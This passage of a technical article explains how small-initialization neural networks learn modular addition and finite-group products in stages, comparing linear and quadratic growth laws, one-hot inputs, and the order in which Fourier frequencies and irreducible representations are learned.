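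Both tasks require a shifted copy of x as output, so an unlearned frequency k adds |x̂[k]|²/p to the loss in both. With the encoding from the p = 20 experiment, the loss in both tasks should fall from 6.56 to 1.56, then 0.31, then 0 as the networks learn frequencies 1, 3 and 5.

However, the Fourier basis has a different origin in the two tasks. Every matrix has a singular value decomposition, so any linear problem with whitened inputs separates into modes. Modular addition relates three things, two inputs and an output, and a three-way table usually has no orthogonal basis that separates it. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) traces the separation to the training data. For each fixed a, the table that matches every b with its correct answer a + b is a shift matrix. The p shift matrices commute, so they share a set of eigenvectors, the Fourier vectors.

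In the table below, strength means the singular value in a linear network and the size of the Fourier coefficient in modular addition.

| | Linear network | Modular addition |
|---|---|---|
| Component learned in one step | Singular mode | Fourier frequency |
| Order | Strongest first | Usually strongest first |
| Loss on a plateau | Sum over unlearned modes | Sum over unlearned frequencies |
| Growth rate near zero | Proportional to size | Proportional to size squared |
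| Starting scale cut from 0.01 to 0.0001 | Wait doubles | Wait grows about 100-fold |
| Strength halved | Wait doubles | Wait grows eightfold |
| Neurons needed per component | One | Usually six |

### Two growth laws

Let r be the size of the weights along one component. In a linear network with aligned weights, dr/dt = s r, where s is the singular value. In a modular addition neuron with aligned phases and equal lengths, dr/dt = g r², where g is the growth rate g_k from the plateau equations. Starting from r(0), the two reach size 1 after

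log(1/r(0))/s and (1/r(0) − 1)/g.

For p = 20, these formulas give the following waits, measured from the start of training.

| Frequency (size of coefficient) | 1 (10) | 3 (5) | 5 (2.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying, start at 0.01 | 0.92 | 3.7 | 14.7 |
| Copying, start at 0.0001 | 1.84 | 7.4 | 29.5 |
| Adding, start at 0.01 | 6.3 | 50 | 401 |
| Adding, start at 0.0001 | 632 | 5,060 | 40,500 |

The squared growth law explains why the wait in modular addition depends so heavily on the starting scale, but it does not explain the eightfold ratio between frequencies. In both networks the wait is inversely proportional to the growth rate, so doubling the rate halves the wait. The eightfold ratio comes from how the rate depends on x. In copying, x appears twice, as input and as target, so halving a coefficient divides the rate by four. In modular addition, x appears three times, so halving a coefficient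 divides the rate by eight.

The weaker components also grow by different amounts in the two networks while the strongest one is being learned. In the copying network, by the time the component at frequency 1 reaches size 1, the one at frequency 3 has grown about threefold, from 0.01 to 0.032. With the smaller start, it has grown tenfold, from 0.0001 to 0.001. In the adding network, the component at frequency 3 has grown by only 14% with either start.

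A similar contrast appears between neurons that differ only in their starting size. Suppose two neurons start at sizes 0.010 and 0.009, and each grows at a rate equal to its size. When the first reaches 1, the second is at 0.9, and the same is true for any smaller starting sizes in the same ratio. If each instead grows at a rate equal to the square of its size, the second is only at 0.083 when the first reaches 1, and at 0.0009 if both starting sizes are a hundred times smaller.

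Squared growth does not depend on the squared loss. Wang and colleagues find the same race near zero between frequencies when the network trains on one-hot inputs with cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification.

### Narrow networks inside wide ones

Kunin and colleagues describe the staircase as an algorithm. Zhang and colleagues ask why gradient flow should behave like that algorithm, and their answer starts from the fact that a wide network contains the solutions of narrower ones. They consider any layer that adds up the outputs of its units, which may be neurons, convolutional kernels or attention heads. Take a network with H − 1 units at a point where its gradient is zero. They prove that one can add another unit so that the output stays the same and the gradient stays zero:

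- With any activation, the new unit can copy the input weights of an existing unit and take over a share of its output weights.
- If a unit with zero input weights always outputs zero, the new unit can have all its weights at zero. This is the dormant neuron of AGF.
- If units are linear in their input weights, the new unit can combine the weights of several existing units, which then adjust their output weights to compensate.

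They call the resulting points embedded fixed points. For example, the best solution of a one-neuron network reappears in a fifty-neuron network as a point with zero gradient. This point is often a saddle, because the extra neurons could lower the loss further.

Between these saddles, gradient flow travels near invariant manifolds, which are sets of weights it cannot leave once it is on them. For example, two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal. A unit with zero weights stays at zero if zero input weights give zero output. In a linear network, units whose weights are linearly dependent stay dependent. On each of these manifolds, the network computes a function that a narrower network could also compute, and the narrower network's width is called the effective width of the original network.

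In this account, the network leaves a saddle along a path close to a manifold with one more effective unit, then approaches a fixed point on that manifold, which is the next saddle. The fixed points and manifolds exist for any training data. But random starting weights do not lie exactly on a manifold, so something during the plateau has to bring the network close to one.

### Separation between directions and between units

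Linear networks approach a manifold because some directions grow faster than others, which aligns all the neurons with the strongest mode. By the end of the plateau, the weight matrices are close to rank one, and a linear network with rank-one weights has an effective width of one. During the next plateau, the same neurons acquire a second direction.

In quadratic networks, the separation occurs between units. Zhang and colleagues study units that output w uᵀZ(x)u, where w is a single number, u a weight vector and Z(x) any matrix computed from the input. Near zero, gradient flow becomes

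dw/dt = uᵀMu, du/dt = 2wMu,

where M is the average of Z(x) times the target. Their Proposition 5 assumes that M is symmetric and has both positive and negative eigenvalues, and that the starting weights are random with scale ε. When the first unit reaches ordinary size, all the others are still of size ε, with probability 1.

The derivation reduces each unit to one equation for a single growth factor, because the growth factors of u along the different eigenvectors of M are powers of one another and a conserved quantity links their sizes to w. That factor diverges at a finite time inversely proportional to ε. Because the units start differently, the gaps between their divergence times are also proportional to 1/ε. The first unit therefore becomes large while the others have grown only by factors that do not depend on ε.

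The two mechanisms produce different weights. A linear network between drops has low-rank weights spread over all its neurons, while a quadratic network has a few large units and many near zero. Zhang and colleagues point out that the second kind is easier to prune, that is, to delete units from without changing what the network computes. The p = 20 network for modular addition resembles the second kind in that each trained neuron belongs to one frequency.

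Marchetti and colleagues use learning rates that make neurons grow exponentially, which effectively moves modular addition closer to the linear case. The steps then depend on differences in strength, so the theory assumes that the scores that set the learning order are all distinct.

### More units and equal strengths

If differences between units separate the steps, adding units should shorten the plateaus, because the largest values in a larger random sample are closer together. Among ten draws from a standard normal distribution, the two largest average about 1.54 and 1.00. Among a hundred, they average about 2.51 and 2.15. Suppose units start at these values times 0.01 and grow at a rate equal to their size squared. The second unit then lags the first by a time of about 35 in the smaller network and about 7 in the larger one.

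Zhang and colleagues tested this prediction on linear attention, whose heads are quadratic in their key and query weights. Adding heads shortened the plateaus, whereas adding neurons to a linear network hardly changed its loss curve. In a separate demonstration, they used only ten quadratic neurons because a large number makes the plateaus very short.

They also varied the data, using three components whose strengths followed a power law. Making the strengths more similar shortened the plateaus in both models. When the strengths were equal, the linear network had only its initial plateau, then learned all three components in a single drop in the loss. Linear attention with 25 heads still had several plateaus.

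On real images, the linear mechanism seems to explain the timing fairly well. Zhang and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks with 1,000 neurons to distinguish pairs of handwritten digits. The plateau between the two drops was longer for 3 and 5, which look alike, than for 0 and 1. In the linear network, the singular value that governs this plateau is 1.38 for the first pair and 3.90 for the second.

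In modular addition with a general encoding vector, both the data and the random start separate the frequencies. The wait for frequency k is about 1/(g_k r(0)), where g_k comes from the data and r(0) from the random start. More neurons should shorten the first plateau, because they raise the largest r(0). But they should not remove the plateau between two frequencies of clearly different strength, because different growth rates leave a gap even when the starting values are equal. When the encoding's Fourier coefficients are equal, as with one-hot inputs, only the random start separates the frequencies.

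### How far the quadratic result reaches

Proposition 5, as stated, does not cover modular addition. A modular addition neuron is quadratic in its input weights, as the proposition requires, but it outputs a vector of p numbers instead of a single number.

The proposition does apply to a network that learns only one coordinate of the answer. If we stack u and v into one vector, Z(x) contains the products of all pairs of input entries. Neither input alone correlates with a centred answer, so only products between the two inputs contribute to M. The non-zero eigenvalues of M are ±|x̂[k]|³/p², with the same cubic dependence on |x̂[k]| as before.

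For the full vector output, a scaling argument gives the same separation at the first jump. Kunin and colleagues prove that multiplying a dormant neuron's starting weights by α leaves the path of its direction unchanged, multiplies its size by α and, for κ = 3, stretches its time by 1/α. All dormant neurons share this stretch, so when the first one takes off, each of the others has grown by a factor that does not depend on α, and its weights are still of order α. The argument uses only the equations for dormant neurons and assumes that no two take off at exactly the same time.

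He and colleagues prove a related result for vector outputs and any finite group. Under a projected form of gradient flow, almost every random start leads each neuron towards a single irreducible representation, which for addition means a single frequency. Their result concerns the direction each neuron takes, whereas Proposition 5 concerns which unit becomes large first.

The comparison weakens after the first jump. Zhang and colleagues describe each step as typically adding one effective unit, and they consider a solution simpler if it needs fewer units. In modular addition, a single neuron removes only a ninth of its frequency's loss, and an exact fit usually takes six neurons. One visible drop in the loss therefore corresponds to several of their steps, and the number of frequencies learned is not the effective width.

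The width experiment suggests how those smaller steps might merge. With many neurons, several have almost equally good starts at the strongest frequency, so they should activate in quick succession. Kunin and colleagues' assumption that neurons activate in groups would then be more realistic for wide networks. But for a fixed number of neurons, the gaps between activations grow in proportion to 1/α, so whether the steps merge depends on which limit is taken first, many neurons or small α.

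Zhang and colleagues derive the separation near zero for quadratic networks and argue that later saddles repeat the process, but they do not claim a full proof. They leave open whether the current saddle alone determines the next one. In modular addition, the current saddle alone cannot determine the timing of the next one, because the dormant neurons keep the growth they gained on earlier plateaus.

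### Tanh networks: alignment without a sequence of saddles

Zhang and colleagues use the tanh activation to show why early alignment does not guarantee a staircase. Tanh is almost linear near zero, so the neurons of a tanh network with tiny weights turn towards a common line, as they do in a linear network.

In a linear network, neurons with proportional weights keep them proportional and act as one neuron. In a tanh network, they do so only while the weights are small. Because tanh(2z) is not 2 tanh(z), the neurons compute functions of different shapes once their weights grow. Their gradients are then no longer proportional, so their weights can stop being proportional too. Rank-one weights therefore generally do not form an invariant manifold in a tanh network, and do not lead it to a saddle with one effective unit. Zhang and colleagues conclude that tanh networks probably do not move from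 saddle to saddle in general.

Their simulation used 50 tanh neurons, two-dimensional inputs and a target made by two tanh neurons. The weights lay close to a line just after the first sharp drop in the loss, but the theory could not predict how they would change after that. With the activation z·tanh(z), which behaves like z² near zero, the network did follow the quadratic pattern, with one large neuron on the intermediate plateau and two at the end.

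The square activation does not have this problem, because the weights at which all but a few neurons are zero form an invariant manifold.

Activations with a linear part can also behave like the square on modular addition, because the equations for early training depend on the data as well as the activation. Wang and colleagues analyse activations of the form c₁z + ½c₂z² near zero. On the full addition table, knowing one input leaves every answer equally likely, so the linear part is uncorrelated with the answer and drops out of the leading equations, leaving a term proportional to c₂. GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, has a non-zero c₂, so its early training on this task should resemble that of a quadratic network even though GELU is nearly linear at zero. In their GELU experiments, most neurons shrank towards zero, while a few grew and had their weights concentrated on one frequency. Weight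 decay, which constantly pulls all weights towards zero, caused the shrinking, so the experiments do not isolate the effect of unequal growth. For tanh, c₂ is zero, so this leading term vanishes too.

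## One-hot inputs: when all frequencies are equally strong

Most experiments on modular addition use one-hot inputs, the case where the theory predicts the least about the order in which frequencies are learned. The rule is that the frequency with the largest coefficient comes first, but every non-zero frequency of a one-hot vector has a coefficient of size 1. Any of them can therefore be the dominant frequency in Kunin and colleagues' theorem on the best weights for a dormant neuron, and all have the same maximal utility and the same lower bound on the waiting time. The theory still predicts how much the loss falls at each step. For p = 23, there are 11 frequencies, the loss starts at 0.478, and each frequency the network fits lowers it by 0.043.

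If p is prime, every nonzero frequency has the same chance of being learned first. Multiplying every number in the addition table by 5, modulo p, gives the same table with its rows and columns in a new order, because 5a + 5b = 5(a + b). Independent random weights are just as likely in the new order as in the old. A wave of frequency k in the new numbering has frequency 5k in the old one, so k and 5k are equally likely to come first. Other multipliers connect any other pair of nonzero frequencies in the same way.

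All frequencies are also equally strong in the shift matrices that Wang and colleagues find in the training data. A shift multiplies each complex Fourier wave by a number of magnitude 1, so no shift strengthens one wave relative to another.

In the p = 20 experiment with unequal coefficients, each neuron ended up with a single frequency, the network gained its frequencies one at a time, and their order was predictable. With one-hot inputs, the evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

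### The race inside one neuron

When all frequencies are equally strong in the data, the random initialization determines which ones the network learns. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* explains how, for a network trained on one-hot inputs with cross-entropy that applies the same input weights to both numbers. At each frequency, a neuron's input weights contain a cosine with amplitude A and phase φ, and its output weights contain one with amplitude B and phase ψ. The misalignment is δ = 2φ − ψ, which follows from the earlier phase condition when the two input phases are equal and the phase of x is zero.

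Near zero the network gives every answer a probability of about 1/p, and with the square activation gradient flow reduces to

dA/dt = 2pAB cos δ,

dB/dt = pA² cos δ,

dδ/dt = −p(4B + A²/B) sin δ.

(The paper's main text has a minus sign inside the last bracket, but the derivation in its appendix gives the plus sign.) The same three equations, with the same constants, hold at every frequency.

The phases settle early. The equations conserve A² − 2B² and A²B sin δ, so a part can grow only if its misalignment shrinks. If A and B both start at h and δ starts at 60°, δ has fallen to 5° by the time B reaches 1.8h. When h is small, the part is by then aligned but still far too small to affect the output.

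After alignment, the height a follows the squared growth law, da/dt = a², in suitable units of time. The table shows two frequencies in one neuron with starting heights of 0.020 and 0.018.

| Time | 0 | 25 | 40 | 45 | 48 | 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First frequency | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Second frequency | 0.018 | 0.033 | 0.064 | 0.095 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| First frequency's share of their squared size | 55% | 60% | 71% | 82% | 93% | 98% |

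The weight on the second frequency grows more than eightfold without ever shrinking, but the weight on the first grows much faster near the end. A neuron can therefore finish with almost all its weight on one frequency even though nothing suppresses the others.

### Starting size usually counts for more than phase

Corollary 6.1 of the same paper isolates the effect of phase by assuming that all frequencies in a neuron start at the same height h in both layers, with independent random phases. With high probability for large p, the frequency with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate the neuron within a time of order log p/(ph).

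The proof first shows that if one frequency starts closer to alignment than another, its height never falls below the other's. The next step is to track the ratio of the winner's height to the runner-up's. Once this ratio exceeds 1, it grows faster the larger it gets.

But the lead can take a long time to become large. For p = 23, the smallest of 11 random misalignments between 0° and 180° averages 15°, and the next smallest averages 30°. Solving the equations for these two values gives take-off times of about 0.626/(ph) and 0.635/(ph), where h is the starting height. These differ by only 1.5%. The winner must grow roughly 500-fold before it is ten times as tall as the runner-up. Starting from h = 0.001, it would reach that tenfold lead at a height of about 0.5. Starting from h = 0.02, which the paper uses in one of its plots, the runner-up would still be about half as tall as the winner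 when the winner reached 1.

Equal starting sizes are also a special case. A frequency that starts just 1.5% larger in both layers makes up for being misaligned by 30° instead of 15°. With independent Gaussian weights, initial sizes vary far more across frequencies, with a standard deviation of about half their mean. In practice, size should therefore determine which frequency wins in most cases, and phase should matter mainly for frequencies that start badly misaligned. In the paper's plot of final size against initial size and phase, frequencies that start close to 180° out of alignment stay negligible whatever their initial size.

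### Blow-up times

Wang and colleagues give the two inputs separate weights, as in the quadratic network of Kunin and colleagues, and compare the growth of frequencies by their blow-up times. In the equations for small weights, each frequency reaches infinite size after a finite time. Real weights stay finite because the equations fail once the neuron affects the output, which happens at roughly the blow-up time. Wang and colleagues conclude in Proposition 2 that the frequency with the earliest blow-up time becomes the neuron's dominant one. As that time approaches, its size diverges and its misalignment tends to zero, while the sizes of the other frequencies stay finite. Weight decay adds a cut-off, so a frequency whose blow-up time is too late never grows large.

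For aligned phases, the blow-up time follows from the three starting lengths. The squares of A_u, A_v and A_w all grow at the same rate, 2A_uA_vA_w in suitable units of time. Writing s for their common increase gives

T = ½ ∫ ds / √((s + A_u²)(s + A_v²)(s + A_w²)), from s = 0 to infinity.

Three equal lengths r blow up at T = 1/r, as in the toy race. Unequal lengths with nearly the same combined norm take longer. For example, three lengths of 0.010 blow up at T = 100, but lengths of 0.015, 0.008 and 0.003 do so at about T = 120. A frequency that starts strong in one weight vector can therefore blow up later than one that starts balanced across all three.

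### Does each neuron end with one frequency?

The main experiment in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* trains a wide network of 512 ReLU neurons on all 529 sums modulo 23. After training, cosines of a single frequency fit each neuron's weights almost perfectly, and the output phase is twice the input phase. All 11 frequencies appear, each in roughly the same number of neurons, and the phases of neurons that share a frequency are spread evenly around the circle.

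ReLU also gives a neuron at frequency k small components at multiples of k. The push towards the r-th multiple is weaker than the push towards k by a factor of about r², so at the third multiple it is about a ninth as strong.

The proof guarantees that a neuron keeps a single frequency as long as the weights stay within a fixed multiple of their starting size. It doesn't cover growth beyond that, so the evidence that fully trained neurons each have a single frequency comes from the experiment.

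In a smaller experiment, Wang and colleagues followed 50 GELU neurons on the full addition table modulo 7, and only about half developed a dominant frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) shows that a single neuron trained with cross-entropy may not learn a frequency at all. It can die, or stay active and memorize one entry of the table. This is consistent with the race near zero, because a lone neuron has no others to cancel its unwanted terms and so may move away from a pure cosine once its output matters.

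### Do the frequencies arrive one at a time?

The best theoretical evidence that networks can learn equally strong frequencies one at a time comes from a simplified network. *Vanishing Initialization Turns Diagonal Tensor Gradient Flow into Greedy Matching* (2026) studies hidden units that multiply a number from the first input by a number from the second, then multiply the result by an output vector. The weights start as complex Gaussian numbers of scale σ. In complex form, modular addition is a sum of p equally strong Fourier components, counting k and p − k separately and including k = 0.

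For a fixed p and a fixed number of units, the paper finds the limit of training as σ goes to zero. From almost every starting point, the loss follows a staircase, and each component learned lowers it by 1/p of its initial value. The network therefore learns the components in separate steps even though they are equally strong. One unit of this kind can fit a whole component, so training pairs units with components, and the fastest available pair always forms next.

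The quadratic network is a harder case because an exact fit usually needs six neurons per frequency. When one frequency has a clearly larger coefficient, its group of neurons has time to form before the next frequency starts to grow. With one-hot inputs, all frequencies are equally strong, so the second-best neuron at frequency 4 may well start behind the best neuron at frequency 9. The loss could then fall in many small drops that alternate between frequencies. Neurons would still activate one at a time, but the network would be learning several frequencies at once. An active neuron's errors counteract this by favouring dormant neurons at the same frequency that can cancel them. Whether this effect is strong enough to complete the group before another frequency starts to grow depends on the random initialization.

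Width and starting scale also matter. In the toy race, growing from 0.1 to 1 takes 9 units of time. The table gives the delay between the take-offs of two frequencies whose best starts across all neurons differ by 2.5% or 20%.

| Better start | Other start 2.5% smaller | Other start 20% smaller |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 1.3 | 12.5 |
| 0.0002 | 128 | 1,250 |

The best starts lie closer together in wide networks, so the left column is more typical of them. If each frequency started 2.5% behind the one before, about seven would rise at once in a wide network started at 0.02. In the same network started at 0.0002, they would rise at well-separated times.

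The published measurements do not settle what happens in practice. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tracks all 11 frequencies inside one neuron, where frequency 7 starts with the smallest misalignment and becomes clearly stronger than the others after about 1,000 steps. This shows how one frequency comes to dominate a neuron, but not when frequency 7 first appears in the whole network's output.

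The paper reports that quadratic networks often train unstably, because a few neurons with well-aligned phases outgrow the rest and dominate the output. Squared growth should separate neurons in this way. In the paper's ReLU network, however, all the neurons finish at nearly the same size. ReLU neurons grow exponentially near zero, which does not magnify small differences in starting size, so the frequencies may well have risen together, though the final sizes alone cannot confirm this.

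Nobody seems to have published the one-hot counterpart of the p = 20 plot, which would show output power at every frequency over time for a narrow and a wide network, both trained from very small initial weights.

Even if the frequencies did arrive singly, the drops would have equal heights only under squared loss. With cross-entropy, a network can give the right answers well before it has every frequency. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* tests this with 128 hand-set neurons of fixed size, divided among different numbers of frequencies:

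| Frequencies used, p = 23 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy loss | 1.64 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 3 × 10⁻⁸ | 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Random guessing gives a loss of 3.14, so the first few frequencies account for nearly all of the visible drop. Cross-entropy also tolerates errors that squared loss would not. Because this network shares its input weights, aligned neurons cannot cancel all their unwanted terms, and false peaks remain at twice each input. For 3 + 7, the correct answer 10 gets a relative score of 10.5, while 6 and 14 each get 4.75 and all other numbers get −1. The correct answer still scores highest, and larger weights increase its margin.

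### What the starting weights can predict

When p is prime, the symmetry between frequencies makes it impossible to predict their order from the data, but the first to take off can be predicted from the starting weights. While all neurons are dormant, each frequency in each neuron has its own blow-up time, and the frequency with the earliest one takes off first. Later frequencies are harder to predict because the active neurons change the residual at their own frequencies.

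Wang and colleagues tested such a prediction for individual neurons. In their experiment modulo 7, they ran the simplified equations and the GELU network from identical starting weights. Both gave the same dominant frequency for 93% of the neurons that developed one. There are only three frequencies modulo 7, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. The sample was small, around 25 neurons, and the experiment did not test the order in which the network acquires frequencies.

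In an earlier study, *Survival of the Fittest Representation*, Ding, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Each number had its own trainable vector of 128 entries, which is equivalent to a one-hot input followed by a linear layer. The weights started with a standard deviation of 1, so all 29 frequencies were already strong. Under heavy weight decay most of them faded, and usually only three to five survived. This is the reverse of a staircase, in which a network acquires frequencies one at a time.

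Initial strength mattered there too. Ding and colleagues trained networks from ten starting embeddings, 50 times each, varying the other weights and the training examples, and counted how often each frequency survived. Survival correlated with initial strength at 0.85. A frequency survived almost every time when they made it much stronger than the rest, and rarely when they shrank it. In another test, they started all but two frequencies near zero. The stronger of the two always survived, but frequencies that had started near zero sometimes grew as well.

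Ding and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to predict survival from each frequency's initial strength and early growth, and it was right 83.8% of the time. If four of 29 frequencies survive, predicting that none will is right 86% of the time, so the classifier's accuracy means little unless they balanced the numbers of surviving and non-surviving frequencies. The interventions on single frequencies are better evidence that the starting weights influence which frequencies survive.

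## Other finite groups and longer sequences

Adding numbers modulo p is one case of combining elements of a finite group. Marchetti and colleagues extend the theory to every finite group and to sequences of any length. Their network receives k encoded elements g₁, …, g_k and must output the encoding of their product g₁g₂…g_k. In this section, k is the length of the sequence, not a frequency label. The network learns irreducible representations one at a time, and Fourier frequencies are a special case of these.

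### The symmetries of a triangle

An equilateral triangle has six symmetries: leaving it alone, turning it by 120° or 240°, and reflecting it in one of three axes. We can chain any two and undo any one, so they form a group, called D₃. Unlike in addition, the order matters. Reflecting the triangle and then turning it by 120° gives a different result from turning it first.

A representation assigns a matrix to each element of a group, so that chaining two elements corresponds to multiplying their matrices. It is irreducible, or an irrep for short, if no choice of coordinates splits all its matrices into smaller blocks. D₃ has three irreps:

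- The trivial irrep assigns the number 1 to every symmetry.
- The sign irrep assigns 1 to rotations and −1 to reflections. This respects chaining because two reflections make a rotation.
- The two-dimensional irrep assigns to each symmetry the 2 × 2 matrix that moves the points of the plane accordingly.

| Symmetry | Trivial | Sign | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
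| Identity | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Turn by 120° | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Turn by 240° | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | −0.87 | −0.5 |
| Reflection 1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| Reflection 2 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.5 |
| Reflection 3 | 1 | −1 | −0.5 | −0.87 | −0.87 | 0.5 |

The last four columns hold the entries of the 2 × 2 matrices. All six columns are perpendicular to one another, so any list of six numbers is a sum of multiples of them, just as a list of p numbers is a sum of cosines. This works for every finite group because the squares of the irreps' dimensions add up to the number of elements, here 1 + 1 + 4 = 6.

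For addition modulo p, every irrep is one-dimensional and maps a to e^(2πima/p) for some frequency m. The irreps for m and p − m are complex conjugates and together make up one real frequency.

The Fourier coefficient of an encoding vector x at an irrep ρ is

x̂[ρ] = Σ ρ(g)† x[g], summed over all elements g,

where † means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates. If ρ has dimension n, the coefficient is an n × n matrix. The order of learning depends on its operator norm ‖x̂[ρ]‖, which is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

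### The product term and the rest

Each neuron now has k input vectors u₁, …, u_k and computes

σ(⟨u₁, x_(g₁)⟩ + … + ⟨u_k, x_(g_k)⟩) w,

where x_g is the encoding of g. The activation σ is a polynomial with leading term z^k and no constant term. For two elements and σ(z) = z², this is the quadratic neuron of the earlier sections.

Expanding σ in terms of the k inner products z₁, …, z_k gives many terms, but only k! z₁z₂…z_k contains every inner product. For example, with three elements and σ(z) = z³, the expansion contains 6z₁z₂z₃ along with terms such as z₁³ and 3z₁²z₂. Marchetti and colleagues separate the product term from the other terms, which they call extraneous.

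As with two inputs, the extraneous terms contribute nothing to a dormant neuron's utility, because each leaves out at least one element of the sequence. They matter only during the drop, when several neurons must cancel them.

The utility is again a sum, now with one term per irrep, and it is largest when a neuron puts all its weight on a single irrep. Splitting the weight across irreps is even less useful for longer sequences. For a sequence of k elements, an irrep with a share q of the neuron's squared norm can contribute at most q^((k+1)/2) times its own maximum. Half the squared norm therefore yields at most 35% of that maximum for two elements and 12.5% for five.

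### The score that sets the order

The irrep that comes next is the one, among those not yet learned, with the highest score

‖x̂[ρ]‖^(k+1) / (Cn)^((k−1)/2).

Here C is 1 if the irrep is the same as its complex conjugate, and 2 otherwise.

The power k + 1, like the cube in modular addition, is the number of times x enters the utility. The denominator penalizes larger irreps. For a weight vector of fixed length, the size of its coefficient matrix is proportional to 1/√(Cn). The utility multiplies k + 1 of these matrices, and the irrep's term also has a factor of Cn, which leaves (Cn)^(−(k−1)/2).

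For modular addition, k = 2, n = 1, and C = 2 for every frequency except p/2. The score is then |x̂|³/√2. The factor √2 is the same for all these frequencies, so their order still follows |x̂|³. The coefficients matter even more with longer sequences, since halving a coefficient divides the score by 8 for two elements and by 64 for five.

Once the network fits an irrep exactly, that irrep's term disappears from the utility and the other terms stay the same, as with frequencies. The scores therefore determine the whole order in advance. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* independently supports the idea that fitted irreps drop out. It finds that, for one-hot inputs and the square activation, once the hidden layer has learned some irreps, the energy that drives further learning has local maxima only at the missing ones.

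The same paper finds the same dependence on dimension. Its energy has a local maximum at every irrep, with height proportional to 1/(Cn). For two elements and one-hot inputs, the score is 1/√(Cn), so the height is proportional to the square of the score. This is expected, because the energy is half the squared length of a vector, and the utility is the inner product of that vector with w.

### The triangle with one-hot inputs

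For a one-hot vector with its 1 at the identity, x̂[ρ] is the identity matrix at every irrep, with operator norm 1. Centring removes only the trivial irrep. In modular addition this left all frequencies tied, except p/2 when p is even. In D₃ the dimensions differ, so the scores do too:

| Elements in the sequence, k | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score of the sign irrep | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
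| Score of the two-dimensional irrep | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.25 |

The theory therefore predicts that the network learns the sign irrep first, by a margin that grows with sequence length. A different encoding could reverse this order. If the coefficient at the two-dimensional irrep is a multiple of the identity matrix, it must be 12% larger than the sign coefficient for the two irreps to tie in sequences of two elements, and 26% larger in sequences of five.

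The depth of the drops follows another rule. Fitting an irrep lowers the loss by Cn/(2|G|) times the sum of the squared entries of x̂[ρ], where |G| is the number of elements in the group. With one-hot inputs this equals Cn²/(2|G|). The loss for D₃ starts at 5/12, falls first by 1/12 when the network learns the sign irrep, and then by the remaining 4/12 when it learns the two-dimensional one. D₃ therefore shows that training does not always make the largest reduction in loss first, although it appeared to in modular addition with an odd p, where the largest coefficient gave both the earliest and the deepest drop.

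Marchetti and colleagues trained networks on D₃ with centred one-hot inputs for sequences of two to five elements. The networks learned the sign irrep first, and the gap before they learned the other irrep grew with sequence length. The order is better evidence than the growing gap, because the experiment used a much larger starting scale for longer sequences (2 × 10⁻⁷ for two elements and 2 × 10⁻³ for five) and the growth law near zero also changes with k. The ratio of the two waiting times would be a cleaner test of the score.

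### Why an order by dimension was hard to see

The idea that networks might learn small irreps first predates this theory. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine two elements of various groups. Their main example was S₅, the group of all 120 rearrangements of five objects. Its non-trivial irreps have dimensions 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6.

Strong universality is the hypothesis that similar networks trained on the same task all learn the same features, while weak universality is the hypothesis that they share only general principles. All the networks examined used irreducible representations (irreps) to compute products, which supported the weak form. Different random seeds led to different sets of irreps, which was evidence against the strong form.

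Chughtai and colleagues also expected simpler irreps to appear first, using dimension as a rough measure of simplicity. In their main network, the sign irrep appeared around epoch 250 and the four-dimensional standard irrep around epoch 50,000. Across 50 seeds, the sign irrep consistently appeared early, but the others did not follow a strict order of dimension. They counted this as further evidence against strong universality.

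Marchetti and colleagues reply that their score does imply an order from low to high dimension, but that for two elements the effect is too subtle to detect easily. The scores for S₅ with one-hot inputs show why:

| Dimension of the irrep | 1 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for two elements | 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Score for five elements | 1 | 0.063 | 0.040 | 0.028 |

For two elements, the sign irrep is well separated from the rest, which are close together. This fits an experiment in which networks reliably learned the sign irrep first and the others in no fixed order.

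But the score cannot explain why those networks were clearly biased toward the standard four-dimensional irrep, since it is the same for both four-dimensional irreps. The networks also used ReLU activations and weight decay, and were trained on only part of the multiplication table.

When networks train on only part of the table, a bias towards small irreps could come from the missing data as well as from the score. *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* proves that an irrep of dimension n remains a local maximum of the energy if the number of training pairs is at least of order n²|G| log|G|. By this estimate, the six-dimensional irrep of S₅, which no network learned in the 50 runs, needs 36 times as many pairs as a one-dimensional irrep.

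Levine (2026) writes in *Math for AI safety* that we still discover "after the fact" which irreps training selects. That remains a fair description of networks like those trained on S₅. The score predicts the selected irreps in advance only under the theory's conditions.

### What the theory assumes

Some of these conditions concern the encoding vector, which must be centred. Each coefficient x̂[ρ] must be either zero or an invertible matrix, and the scores of the irreps present must be distinct, counting conjugate irreps as one. Almost every random x satisfies these last two conditions. One-hot vectors always have invertible coefficients but often have tied scores. There are no ties for D₃, but there are two for S₅, one between its four-dimensional irreps and one between its five-dimensional irreps.

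Invertibility matters because if a coefficient sends some direction to zero, the network gets no information about part of the irrep. Unequal stretching may also cause problems, for a reason that depends on the form of the weights at a single irrep. In the solutions that Marchetti and colleagues construct, the weights' coefficient matrices have rank one. For the triangle with one-hot inputs, such a weight vector is given by two arrows a and b in the plane. Its entry at the symmetry g is a·ρ(g)b, the component along a of the arrow obtained by applying g to b.

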